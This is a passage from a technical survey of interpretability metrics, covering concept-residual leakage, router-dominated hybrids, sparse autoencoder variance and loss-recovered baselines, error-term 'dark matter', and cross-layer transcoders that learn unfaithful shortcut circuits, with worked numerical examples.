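The concepts and the side channel can also carry some of the same information. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to reduce this overlap. Two remove linear correlation, one by transforming the activations and the other by adding a penalty to the loss. The third penalises an estimate of mutual information, which is zero only if the two channels are independent.

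Linear methods can miss a dependence completely. Let a concept's contribution k be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the side channel hold u = k². The covariance is

E[k × k²] − E[k] × E[k²] = 0 − 0 × ⅔ = 0

although k determines u exactly. Steerling-8B's independence loss has this limitation. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the model's output layer is linear, so the contributions to a logit simply add. That is a reasonable way to keep the two contributions separate, but even full independence wouldn't make the unlabelled concepts readable.

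Zabounidis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how low these statistics must be to prevent overlap. They prefer to replace one channel's content with content from a random other input and measure the accuracy. One of their datasets, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, and the group serves as the concept. For a model that is otherwise always right, the expected accuracies would be:

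| What the side channel holds | Random concept | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the five classes in the group | 5% | 20% |
| The full class | 100% | 1% |

In the second row, the concept is accurate but does not affect the answer. The test requires care when the concepts are incomplete, because accuracy should then fall even for a model that uses both channels properly.

### Routers that make the decision

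Some surrogates consist of many readable models and a router that chooses among them. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) warn in *REALM* that a router trained jointly with these models can end up doing much of the prediction. Each model may then be easy to read even though the output depends mainly on which model the router chooses.

Their own system, REALM, separates grouping inputs from fitting models. A small network with one hidden layer learns to imitate a larger one. REALM groups inputs by which of the small network's neurons are active, fixes those groups, and then fits a linear model to each. It combines the linear models by weighting each according to how well an input matches its group, and usually one model gets almost all the weight.

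Cheng and colleagues tested whether the router does the predicting by replacing every linear model with a constant, either the average outcome or the class frequencies in its group. Any remaining accuracy must come from the routing. Predictions got worse on all six datasets, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the router does not do the predicting.

If accuracy drops when a constant replaces each group's linear model, that shows only that the router doesn't account for all of the system's accuracy. Measuring the router's share also requires a second null baseline, the accuracy of one constant for all inputs. Suppose the full system is 90% accurate, a constant for each group gives 82%, and a single constant gives 50%. The full system then gains 40 points over the single constant, 32 from routing and 8 from the linear models.

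Cheng and colleagues also make the routing easier to read by training a logistic regression, the explanatory gate, to predict each input's group. Its AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 1.000 on a forest-cover dataset but only 0.738 on Californian house prices, where REALM uses 150 groups. For house prices, a person can therefore read the linear model that made a prediction but has a much less reliable account of why REALM selected it.

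A stronger defence is to let the gate do the routing, so that the readable rule makes the choice. This reduced performance by at most 1.6%, and slightly improved it on two datasets. But for photographs, the gate and the linear models take learned image features as inputs, and those features still need an explanation.

A readable gate isn't enough either. SEE-Net, an earlier system, had a gate score of 1.000 on the house prices, but its prediction error was on average more than six times REALM's and varied greatly between runs.

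### What the total leaves out

The second premise fails when readers apply a share for one part of a model to the whole model. Steerling-8B's concept contribution of 0.876 covers only the last step, after the transformer layers have computed the hidden state. The concept module contains about 4% of the model's parameters.

With the same list of concepts, the module would make up less than 1% of a frontier-scale model. Madsen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that concept contribution will keep rising with training compute. A larger model could therefore have a higher share even though the share describes a smaller fraction of the model.

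Opaque serial depth, a measure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is sensitive to this omission. Counting only the input and output tokens as readable, they put the depth of Gemma 3 27B at no more than 11,662 successive operations for its longest input. Adding a readable layer just before the output would barely lower that number, because almost all the operations come earlier.

Attribution graphs have a similar gap because their scores leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. The best way to avoid overstating what these measures cover is to give the scope with the number, as in "0.876 of the final step". This makes the claim accurate but doesn't explain any more of the model.

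### Coverage of the easy cases

Coverage, the share in a routed hybrid, counts every case but weights them all equally. The training objective rewards rules for taking over cases with little loss of accuracy, so it favours the easy ones even if nobody intends that. In the earlier survey on exposure to violence, one rule decided 78% of cases, all of them negative.

The people whose cases go to the black box may also belong disproportionately to one group. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce a hybrid that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

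1. Predict no if the person has no prior crimes and is at least 30.
2. Otherwise, predict yes if the person has more than five prior crimes and is between 24 and 30.
3. Otherwise, predict no if the person has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest, a collection of decision trees.

None of the rules applies to defendants under 24, so they all get opaque decisions. The overall coverage figure doesn't show this.

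Jabbar Zare and colleagues define a group's interpretability coverage as the fraction of its members whose cases the rules decide. The interpretability coverage disparity (ICD) is the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups:

ICD = highest group coverage − lowest group coverage

Suppose rules decide 680 of 800 cases in one group and 20 of 200 in another. Total coverage is 700 out of 1,000, or 0.7, but the groups' coverage is 0.85 and 0.10, so the ICD is 0.75. If new rules decide another 100 cases, all from the first group, total coverage rises to 0.8, but the second group's coverage stays at 0.10 and the ICD grows to 0.875.

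Jabbar Zare and colleagues examined four methods of building hybrids on three datasets common in fairness research. They found substantial disparities when the rules and the black box each decided a sizeable part of the cases. The disparity disappears when either one decides every case, because everyone then gets the same kind of decision.

Individuals can also lose a readable decision by chance. Many hybrids may be about equally accurate but send different people to the black box. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this arbitrariness for a person x as

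ICA(x) = 1 − 2 × |f(x) − ½|

where f(x) is the fraction of these near-equivalent hybrids whose rules cover x. If the rules cover someone in 30 out of 100 hybrids, f is 0.3 and the arbitrariness is 0.6. It is 1 when half of the hybrids cover the person and half don't. Since nobody can list every near-equivalent hybrid, Jabbar Zare and colleagues estimate the score from a large and varied sample.

Limiting the coverage gap during training considerably reduced the disparity for methods that search for an exact optimum, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. In several settings it also made the predictions fairer by standard measures. But the limit applies only to the groups that the developer lists, and it can be met by covering fewer people in the favoured group. It also doesn't depend on which decisions come from the rules, so two groups could have equal coverage even if the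 rules produced only the favourable decisions in one group and only the unfavourable ones in the other.

### One dominant direction

The third premise often fails for variance explained, the usual share for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the problem to extremely large values that language models produce in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. These massive activations help create attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention. In the middle layers of the models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

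Subtracting the average activation, as the standard formula does, doesn't remove this effect. The values are huge on some tokens and small on others, so most of the variation remains.

The correction follows from splitting the error into two perpendicular parts. Squared lengths in perpendicular directions add up, so

total error = error along PC1 + error outside PC1

Let w₁ be the fraction of the variance that lies along PC1. Dividing both sides by the total variance gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

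FVU = w₁ × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) × FVU(outside)

An SAE usually reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, because an error there would be very costly in training. The first term is then close to zero, so

FVU(outside) ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

Delisle and Tan found this approximation accurate to within 0.2% on all the models they measured. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The unexplained fraction was about 890 times larger outside PC1 than overall.

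The 99.96% is much less impressive when compared with a null baseline. A factor of 890 implies that about 99.89% of the variance lies along PC1. A surrogate that reproduced PC1 with no other features would therefore explain 99.89%, and the whole dictionary adds only 0.07 percentage points.

For their remedy, which they call bypass, Delisle and Tan:

1. Find PC1 from a sample of activations.
2. Subtract each activation's component along PC1.
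3. Train the SAE on what is left.
4. Add the component back before the reconstruction enters the language model.

With the same number of active features, the bypass reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models tested. Without the bypass, SAEs used most of their active features on PC1 whenever a massive activation occurred. But about 22% of the variance outside PC1 was still unexplained for Qwen, down from 33.0%.

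Bypass carries PC1 outside the dictionary, as a number that no readable feature accounts for. If PC1 counts as part of the opaque channel, the interpretable share of the total variance falls from 99.96% to about 0.1%, even though the features describe the rest of the activation better than before.

High variance explained is misleading for some dictionaries and nearly accurate for others, depending heavily on how researchers prepare the activations. In Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs, the typical unexplained fraction was 98.8 times as large outside PC1 as overall. Leaving out the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths reduced that ratio to about 1.03 in the layers tested. The ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and between 1.02 and 1.05 for three other public collections.

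Reporting the variance outside PC1 separately corrects the arithmetic, but it doesn't show which of the remaining variance affects the model's predictions. It also leaves out PC1, which the model does use.

### Zero as a baseline

Loss recovered has a similar weakness, because setting an activation to zero can raise the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Zero is nevertheless the baseline in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), *SAEBench* (a standard set of SAE tests, 2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

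In the example from the previous section, the loss was 3.0 originally, 10.0 with zeros and 4.0 with the average activation. A surrogate that always outputs the average has no active features and doesn't respond to the input at all, yet its loss recovered is

1 − (4.0 − 3.0)/(10.0 − 3.0) ≈ 0.86

The SAE in that example had a loss of 3.3 and scored 0.96, so only about 0.10 of its score exceeds what a constant achieves. The score also understates the effect of the 0.3 increase in loss, which multiplies perplexity, a standard measure of a language model's uncertainty, by e^0.3, or about 1.35.

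Massive activations probably make zero an especially generous baseline. Setting the residual stream to zero removes them, and with them the attention sinks the model relies on. A surrogate can then recover some of the loss just by restoring one direction.

Setting features to zero also distorts their ranking. An SAE can build PC1 out of several features whose other components cancel. In a two-number example where PC1 is the first number, the features (5, 5) and (5, −5) add up to (10, 0). Removing the second feature leaves (5, 5), which has a new component of 5 outside PC1. The resulting damage makes the removed feature look important, although another training run might build PC1 from quite different features.

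This happens in practice. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important had no close match in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. With bypass, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models.

Delisle and Tan also replaced each feature's activation with random values from its own distribution. In GPT-2, only 4% of the top 50 features recurred when they did this at every token, compared with 83% when they did it only where the feature was active. Anyone who ranks features by removal should therefore try more than one replacement, and anyone who reports loss recovered can include the score of a constant output, though neither step identifies a single correct baseline.

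### Optimising the number

A measure becomes weaker evidence once training directly optimizes it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly, with a separate feature for every possible activation. It would work like a lookup table and reveal no structure that different inputs share. *SAEBench* likewise treats good reconstruction with few active features as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that small improvements often don't make an SAE more useful.

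Steerling-8B's training directly favours a higher concept contribution. The loss that shrinks the error term adjusts only the part of the model that predicts the unlabelled concepts, so any rise in the share that this loss directly causes must come from those concepts.

Guide Labs' earlier test, the extreme case of this pressure, left out the error term, so concept contribution was 1 by construction. Madsen and colleagues state that this perfect share does not indicate a better decomposition. Leaving out the term also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 36% to about 31%, which is nearly half of the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

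Some of the information that the error term used to carry may have been lost, some may have moved to the unlabelled concepts, and some may have leaked into the labelled ones. Concept contribution is 1 in each case, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

A penalty on reliance, such as the one Debot and Marra use for side channels, applies more selective pressure. It does change how the model works, by making its answers depend less on the side channel. But the penalty targets almost the same quantity as their Sidechannel Independence Score, so a high score after training partly shows that the optimisation succeeded. A test that training did not target, such as filling the side channel with content from random other inputs, gives better evidence.

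Satisfying the penalty also doesn't show that the concepts match their labels. If training lets soft concepts carry extra information, a model can satisfy the penalty by moving information from the side channel into the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues prevent this by training the final predictor on the true concepts, so extra information in the predicted ones has no benefit during training. This method requires concept labels for every training example, and it doesn't correct concepts that the model predicts wrongly in use.

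Developers can also raise the share without changing the training, by counting more units as readable or choosing a weaker baseline. In its published tests, Guide Labs kept the error term and compressed the unlabelled concepts, although each choice lowered concept contribution. It could make those decisions openly because it reported capability alongside the share. A reader who saw only the share would have preferred the model without the error term, which was worse, and the model with uncompressed concepts, which was needlessly large.

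## What the opaque channel carries

How much it matters that an interpretable share falls short of 1 depends on what makes up the rest. For the error terms of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), there are three main hypotheses:

- **Noise.** The error is random variation in the activations, or inaccuracy that the SAE itself introduces. Removing it should do no more harm than any other disturbance of the same size.
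- **Missing features.** The error consists of ordinary features that the dictionary has no room for. It should shrink as dictionaries grow, and a second SAE trained on the error should find readable features in it.
- **Computation that the readable units can't express.** The network may use dense patterns that involve many directions at once, or features that it builds up over several layers. This kind of error should persist in large dictionaries, and removing it should damage particular abilities.

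One error vector can contain all three.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, model the error as a sum:

e = missing features + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is whatever in the activation doesn't reduce to a few directions, including any noise. Introduced error arises when the SAE gives a feature it has learned the wrong strength or direction. Nobody can observe the three terms separately, so Engels and colleagues tested how well a linear formula predicts the error from the activation x:

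e ≈ Bx + b

The matrix B and the vector b are fitted by least squares to predict the SAE's error from x. Suppose x has three numbers and the SAE has features for only the first two. The error is then (0, 0, x₃), which a linear function of x predicts perfectly. Now suppose the SAE has a feature for the first number but sets values below 1.5 to zero. If that number is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the corresponding errors are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the best straight line accounts for only about 7% of their variation. Error from missing features therefore tends to be linearly predictable, while error the SAE introduces often isn't.

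Engels and colleagues applied this test to SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the SAE, the formula predicted the error vector with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that these figures are averages of each coordinate's R², so they aren't shares of the total error. If one coordinate has a variance of 9 and an R² of 0.1, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.9, the average R² is 0.5, but the formula accounts for only 18% of the total variance.

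The size of the error was easier to predict. A separate linear formula predicted its squared length with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. A researcher can use this formula to predict which tokens the SAE will do badly on, but not what it will miss there. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew wider, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues infer that the missing features are mainly in the predictable part. In some other layers the unpredictable part also shrank a little, though few SAEs were available for that comparison.

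For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the total unexplained fraction of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × w^(−0.317)

where w is the number of features. According to this curve, going from 16,384 features to about a million lowers the unexplained fraction from 31% to 22%, and no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, not a proven limit. Noise could produce it, but so could dense structure that the network uses.

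Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the rest, and the features from the predictable part were about five percentage points easier to describe. These differences are in the expected direction but modest for two parts that supposedly differ in kind.

Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. This doesn't distinguish information from noise, because adding back error that the SAE introduced would cancel that error and also lower the loss. A better method of choosing features for each activation, with the dictionary unchanged, hardly reduced the unpredictable part, so the SAE's feature selection is probably not the main cause.

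The linear split can also misclassify errors. An SAE that returned 90% of every activation would leave e = 0.1x, which is perfectly predictable although no feature is missing. Engels and colleagues checked whether such shrinkage was the main cause of the predictable error. If it were, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1, but they measured about 0.5.

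### Fewer missing features in a narrow domain

If an SAE misses features because its dictionary is too small, an SAE trained on a narrower range of text should miss fewer. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs at the same sparsity, and a linear formula predicted less of the remaining error.

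The features also differed. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while example features from a general SAE on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". O'Neill and colleagues also cite a case in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

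This is good evidence that missing features make up part of the error in general-purpose SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Their results don't establish this, because some error remained and they didn't rule out that the model uses it.

### Removing the error terms

Knowing whether an error is predictable gives little evidence of whether the network uses it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested for use more directly by removing error terms from Pythia-70M, a small language model. They studied how the model chooses verb forms, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do". SAEs on the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream split each activation into features and an error term.

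A circuit is a small set of these features and error terms that together account for a behaviour. To test one, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated

performance kept = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, and "nothing" means every feature and error term has its average value. If m is 5 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and 1 for nothing, the circuit keeps 0.75 of the performance.

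The errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. With error terms available, circuits of fewer than 100 parts kept most of the performance. Without the residual-stream errors, the model did badly even when the circuit included many more features. Removing the MLP and attention errors did less harm, probably because an MLP's error affects only what that MLP adds, whereas the residual stream holds everything earlier layers have passed on.

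The error terms weren't enough by themselves either. Removing a few important features eliminated the model's performance on the task even with all the error terms in place. So the model doesn't seem to have a separate, wholly opaque way of choosing the verb.

Removing the opaque channel can do damage either because the network loses information or because the altered activation is so unusual that later layers malfunction. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random perturbations of the same size. Engels and colleagues note that later work found no such gap when the perturbation followed the difference between two real activations instead of a random direction. The extra damage therefore doesn't prove that the reconstruction errors carry special information.

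### Features that form over several layers

A follow-up project studied the same task in the larger Gemma 2 2B, with prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which should continue with a plural verb. When the full model hardly prefers either verb form, the score's denominator is close to zero, so the score can take extreme values. The researchers therefore used only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident. On those prompts, a circuit of about 1,000 parts kept 0.53 of the performance, compared with 0.83 on the full set.

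They then replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages in every layer except the final two, and performance fell to 0.13. When they left those errors out but restored about 25 of the most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, performance rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring features only in layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

Most of the damage therefore passed through a small group of readable features. The network needed the earlier errors to compute those features, which then had most of the effect on the verb. An explanation that began at layer 18 could look nearly complete while leaving out how the network computed those features.

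The project's proposed explanation was cross-layer superposition, an idea from Anthropic. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In the cross-layer version, a feature is also spread over several layers. Suppose "plural subject" has the direction (1, 1, 1) and three layers each add one of the numbers:

| After layer | Part of the feature in the stream |
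|---|---|
| 16 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 17 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 18 | (1, 1, 1) |

The SAE for layer 18 has a feature for the finished direction. The SAEs for layers 16 and 17 may have no features for the fragments, so the fragments end up in the error terms. On this account, restoring the layer 18 feature should repair the damage from removing the fragments.

The researchers had expected a single feature in layer 18 to be enough, but it wasn't. The result could also mean that the errors contain ordinary missing features that later features depend on, or that removing the errors simply makes later layers malfunction. Malfunction alone is unlikely, because the errors evidently held some information about the subject. Inserting error terms from a sentence with the opposite subject number pushed the model towards the other verb form.

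Testing the idea properly required a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several layers at once. It could show whether the features of layer 18 have fragments in earlier layers, and whether those fragments lie in the error terms. The project got stuck at this step because its crosscoders reconstructed activations poorly and many of their features never became active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an earlier crosscoder study that found features with substantial weight in most layers. That finding is consistent with cross-layer superposition but doesn't establish it. The survey adds that a feature spread over several layers needn't cause reconstruction errors in any one of them.

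### Readable neurons beside unreadable ones

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) divides the last MLP of GPT-2 Small into groups of neurons without using an SAE. It gives names and roles to 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons and leaves about 3,040 unexplained. The groups' contributions add up to the MLP's original output, apart from rounding.

Seven of the named neurons respond to signs of ordinary, predictable text, such as a clause that continues or a reference to a date or name. The MLP improves the model's predictions on average when up to four of the seven are active and makes them worse when five or more are. The other 20 named neurons form what Balogh calls an exception handler, which is active on 11.3% of tokens:

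| Group | Neurons | Share of output size on those tokens | Change in perplexity when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core: promotes common words such as "the" and "and" | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators: suppress wrong candidates | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists: detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |

The core group contributes more than twice as much output as the differentiators, but removing it has only about a sixth of the effect of removing them. The three groups' shares of the output add up to 81%, so an interpretable share based on output size would look high. But the readable neurons mostly show when and how the MLP adjusts a prediction, not how the other 3,040 neurons affect the choice between particular words.

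To test whether the unexplained neurons store facts, Balogh added up their contributions on 160 factual prompts. The correct word reached the top ten on only 18 prompts. Balogh concludes that these neurons mainly strengthen or weaken candidates that attention has already supplied. But the perplexity changes in the table come from removing readable neurons, so they don't measure how much the opaque ones matter.

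In the readable account, one neuron reliably indicates whether the exception handler is active, but setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, so it doesn't control the handler. Balogh studied only one small model on Wikipedia text and found no comparable structure in its earlier layers. The 3,040 neurons are opaque when people examine them one at a time, but an SAE might still find readable features in them, so this case doesn't show that they compute anything readable units can't express.

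### When a small error matters

As the earlier additive example showed, a small error can contain everything a network's next step uses if it lies in the right direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an example from Anthropic. Researchers isolated a component that typically held 6% to 7% of the variance in a model's representation of a concept. When they swapped it for the same component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did this in 5%. The small component was the readable one in this case, and nobody has independently replicated the result. But SAE training weights errors by size, so it gives little priority to capturing such a component. SAEs can also use many features for a large component that has little effect. In another study, an SAE used 593 features to represent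 the direction with the most variance, which had no effect on the model's output after the first token.

Averages can also hide important errors. An error that is small on average over a dataset may be large on the few tokens that determine the answer. And when one direction accounts for most of the variance, an error of 1% of the total can be a large share of the variance in the other directions.

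An error term is safe to ignore for a particular purpose if removing it leaves the relevant result unchanged. Suppose a model's logit for "goes" is 4 higher than its logit for "go", and removing all the error terms together changes that difference by 0.5. The features are then enough to explain the choice of verb, but not the model's exact confidence. Removing the errors together is important because removing only some of them can understate their effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing them from a few neighbouring early layers left at least 80% of the performance, but removing them from eight layers at a time did much more damage. Even a harmless removal doesn't prove that the error normally has no effect in the network, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

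The test inputs should also resemble those people will use the explanation for. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike a model's training data activate more SAE features and often leave larger errors. A linear formula can predict much of the variation in error size, so researchers could, with little computation, flag inputs on which the SAE is likely to do badly. This would miss small errors that have a large effect.

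How much the error matters also depends on the claim. To show that a feature contributes to an answer, a researcher can change that feature and leave the error in place. Showing that something doesn't contribute is harder, for example that a medical model's recommendation doesn't depend on the patient's sex. A single direction can encode the patient's sex, so even a very small error term could contain it.

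## Whether a matching surrogate uses the same mechanism

Even if a surrogate's error terms are small enough to ignore, the network may still produce the same numbers in a different way. A surrogate can agree with the original in three respects:

- **Outputs.** Both give the same predictions for the same input.
- **Activations.** Both have the same values at each layer along the way.
- **Responses to intervention.** When a researcher changes the same internal part in both, the rest of each model changes in the same way.

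The third kind of agreement is mechanistic faithfulness. Matching outputs are weak evidence for it because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, comparing outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same answer. Matching activations is a stricter test. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares it to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm.

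Comparing how the surrogate and the network respond to interventions requires choosing which interventions to test. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines the test with two maps, one pairing the states of the two models and the other pairing their interventions, and averages the mismatch over a chosen set of interventions. A surrogate may pass under mild interventions and fail under severe ones, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a description of the interventions used.

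### A match that the error terms guarantee

An error-corrected surrogate passes the first two tests on its own prompt whatever its features, because its error terms are computed by subtraction. Passing them is therefore no evidence that the surrogate uses the network's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it further away.

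Suppose part of a network computes x², and the input is 3. One surrogate estimates the output as 2x and another as 6x, and each adds a constant error term that makes its output correct at 3:

| | Estimate at 3 | Error term | Output at 3 | Output at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x² | – | – | 9 | 16 |
| First surrogate, 2x | 6 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Second surrogate, 6x | 18 | −9 | 9 | 15 |

The second surrogate, 6x − 9, is the first-order Taylor approximation, because it has both the right value and the right slope at 3. The error term guarantees only the value. The comparison is therefore too favourable to the local replacement model, whose slopes depend on what the transcoder happened to learn. The surrogate with the right slope also has the larger error term, so choosing by reconstruction error would select the one with the wrong slope.

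### Anthropic's perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether attribution graphs predict what happens in the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.72. Graph influence predicted how removing a feature affected the model's output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

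This is good evidence that the graphs pick out important connections, but the test has two limits. It uses absolute values, so it doesn't check whether one feature raises or lowers another's activation. Some agreement is also almost automatic because, with attention patterns held fixed, removing feature A changes feature B through the same linear weights used to calculate the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues note that the informative part is the knock-on effect, such as whether the change in B goes on to change feature C and then the output.

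A second test compared the local replacement model with the original more broadly. With attention patterns again fixed, the researchers made the same change to the residual stream in both models at one token position and measured how each model's later activations changed. Some of the changes they made followed an earlier feature, some followed the direction a feature responds to, and others were random.

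One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with the surrogate responding with about the right strength but in a somewhat wrong direction. For example, if the original's activation moves by (1, 0) and the surrogate's by (0.8, 0.6), the movements are equally long but 37 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a squared error of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4.

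Over later layers, the direction of the response gradually became less accurate, and its size could become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the errors in size. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model divides by a number twice as large, so the next layer's input stays about the same length. The surrogate keeps dividing by the old number, so its next layer gets an input twice as long.

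Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but their responses to changes were less accurate in magnitude and slightly less accurate in direction. Per-layer transcoders had directional accuracy similar to that of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest ones it then grew slightly faster than in the CLT.

These results seem at odds with Anthropic's case studies, where changing a feature usually had the expected effect, but the case studies used an easier test. The researchers usually changed a group of similar features together, checked only the direction of the effect, and reported the layer at which the effect was largest. They also often had to push features well past zero. In the acronym example, inhibiting the feature for saying "A" in the middle position had only a minor effect at a strength of −1 but a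 noticeable one at −5.

### Two steps rewritten as one

In a large language model nobody knows the true mechanism, so a surrogate's account of it can't be checked directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* avoids this problem with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

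e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the four results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1 and f and h are 0, so i is 1. If d changes to 1, g and i both become 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The original network computes the final answer, i, from the intermediate values e, f, g and h, but the surrogate computes it directly from the input values a, b, c and d.

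Every error term is zero here, so an attribution graph would get perfect completeness and replacement scores. Only an intervention exposes the difference. If a researcher sets e, f, g and h to zero before they reach the second layer, the original's answer for (1, −1, 1, −1) changes from 1 to 0, while the surrogate's stays at 1.

The sparsity penalty explains why training prefers the shortcut. Each active feature adds λ tanh(c‖D‖a) to the loss, where ‖D‖ is the combined length of everything the feature writes. Let the constants λ and c and the activation all be 1. For the example input, a first-layer feature that writes 1 to both e and g has a combined length of √2 and a penalty of tanh(√2), or about 0.89. There are then two ways to produce i:

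| | Added penalty |
|---|---|
| Activate a second-layer feature that writes 1 to i | tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 |
| Let the first-layer feature write 1 to i as well | tanh(√3) − tanh(√2) ≈ 0.05 |

Both reconstruct the network perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty. If training instead fixes the number of active features, writing to another layer adds no penalty. A per-layer transcoder can't learn this shortcut, because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output. In the same experiment, its second-layer features used only e, f, g and h, as the original neuron does.

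In the online comments, one reader wrote that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for examples. Georg Lange, a co-author, replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly but use different circuits, one for repeated addition and the other for the method taught in school. Another reader noted that a single layer can compute the function and doubted that the missing step mattered. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, which perfect reconstruction doesn't ensure.

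The first reader's test is easy to do by hand for a simple lookup table. Suppose the feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) is active only when a − b + c − d exceeds 3, and the other features have matching rules. For the unfamiliar input (1.5, −1, 0, 0), the original gives e = 1.5 and i = 0.5. The largest of these sums is only 2.5, so no feature is active and the surrogate gives 0. Here the wrong mechanism leads to a wrong prediction, though Lange's multiplication example shows that it doesn't always. Whether the mechanism matters depends on the question. Someone asking whether a model works out an answer or recalls it needs a surrogate with the right steps as well as the right predictions.

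The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all of the contribution to the top prediction in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

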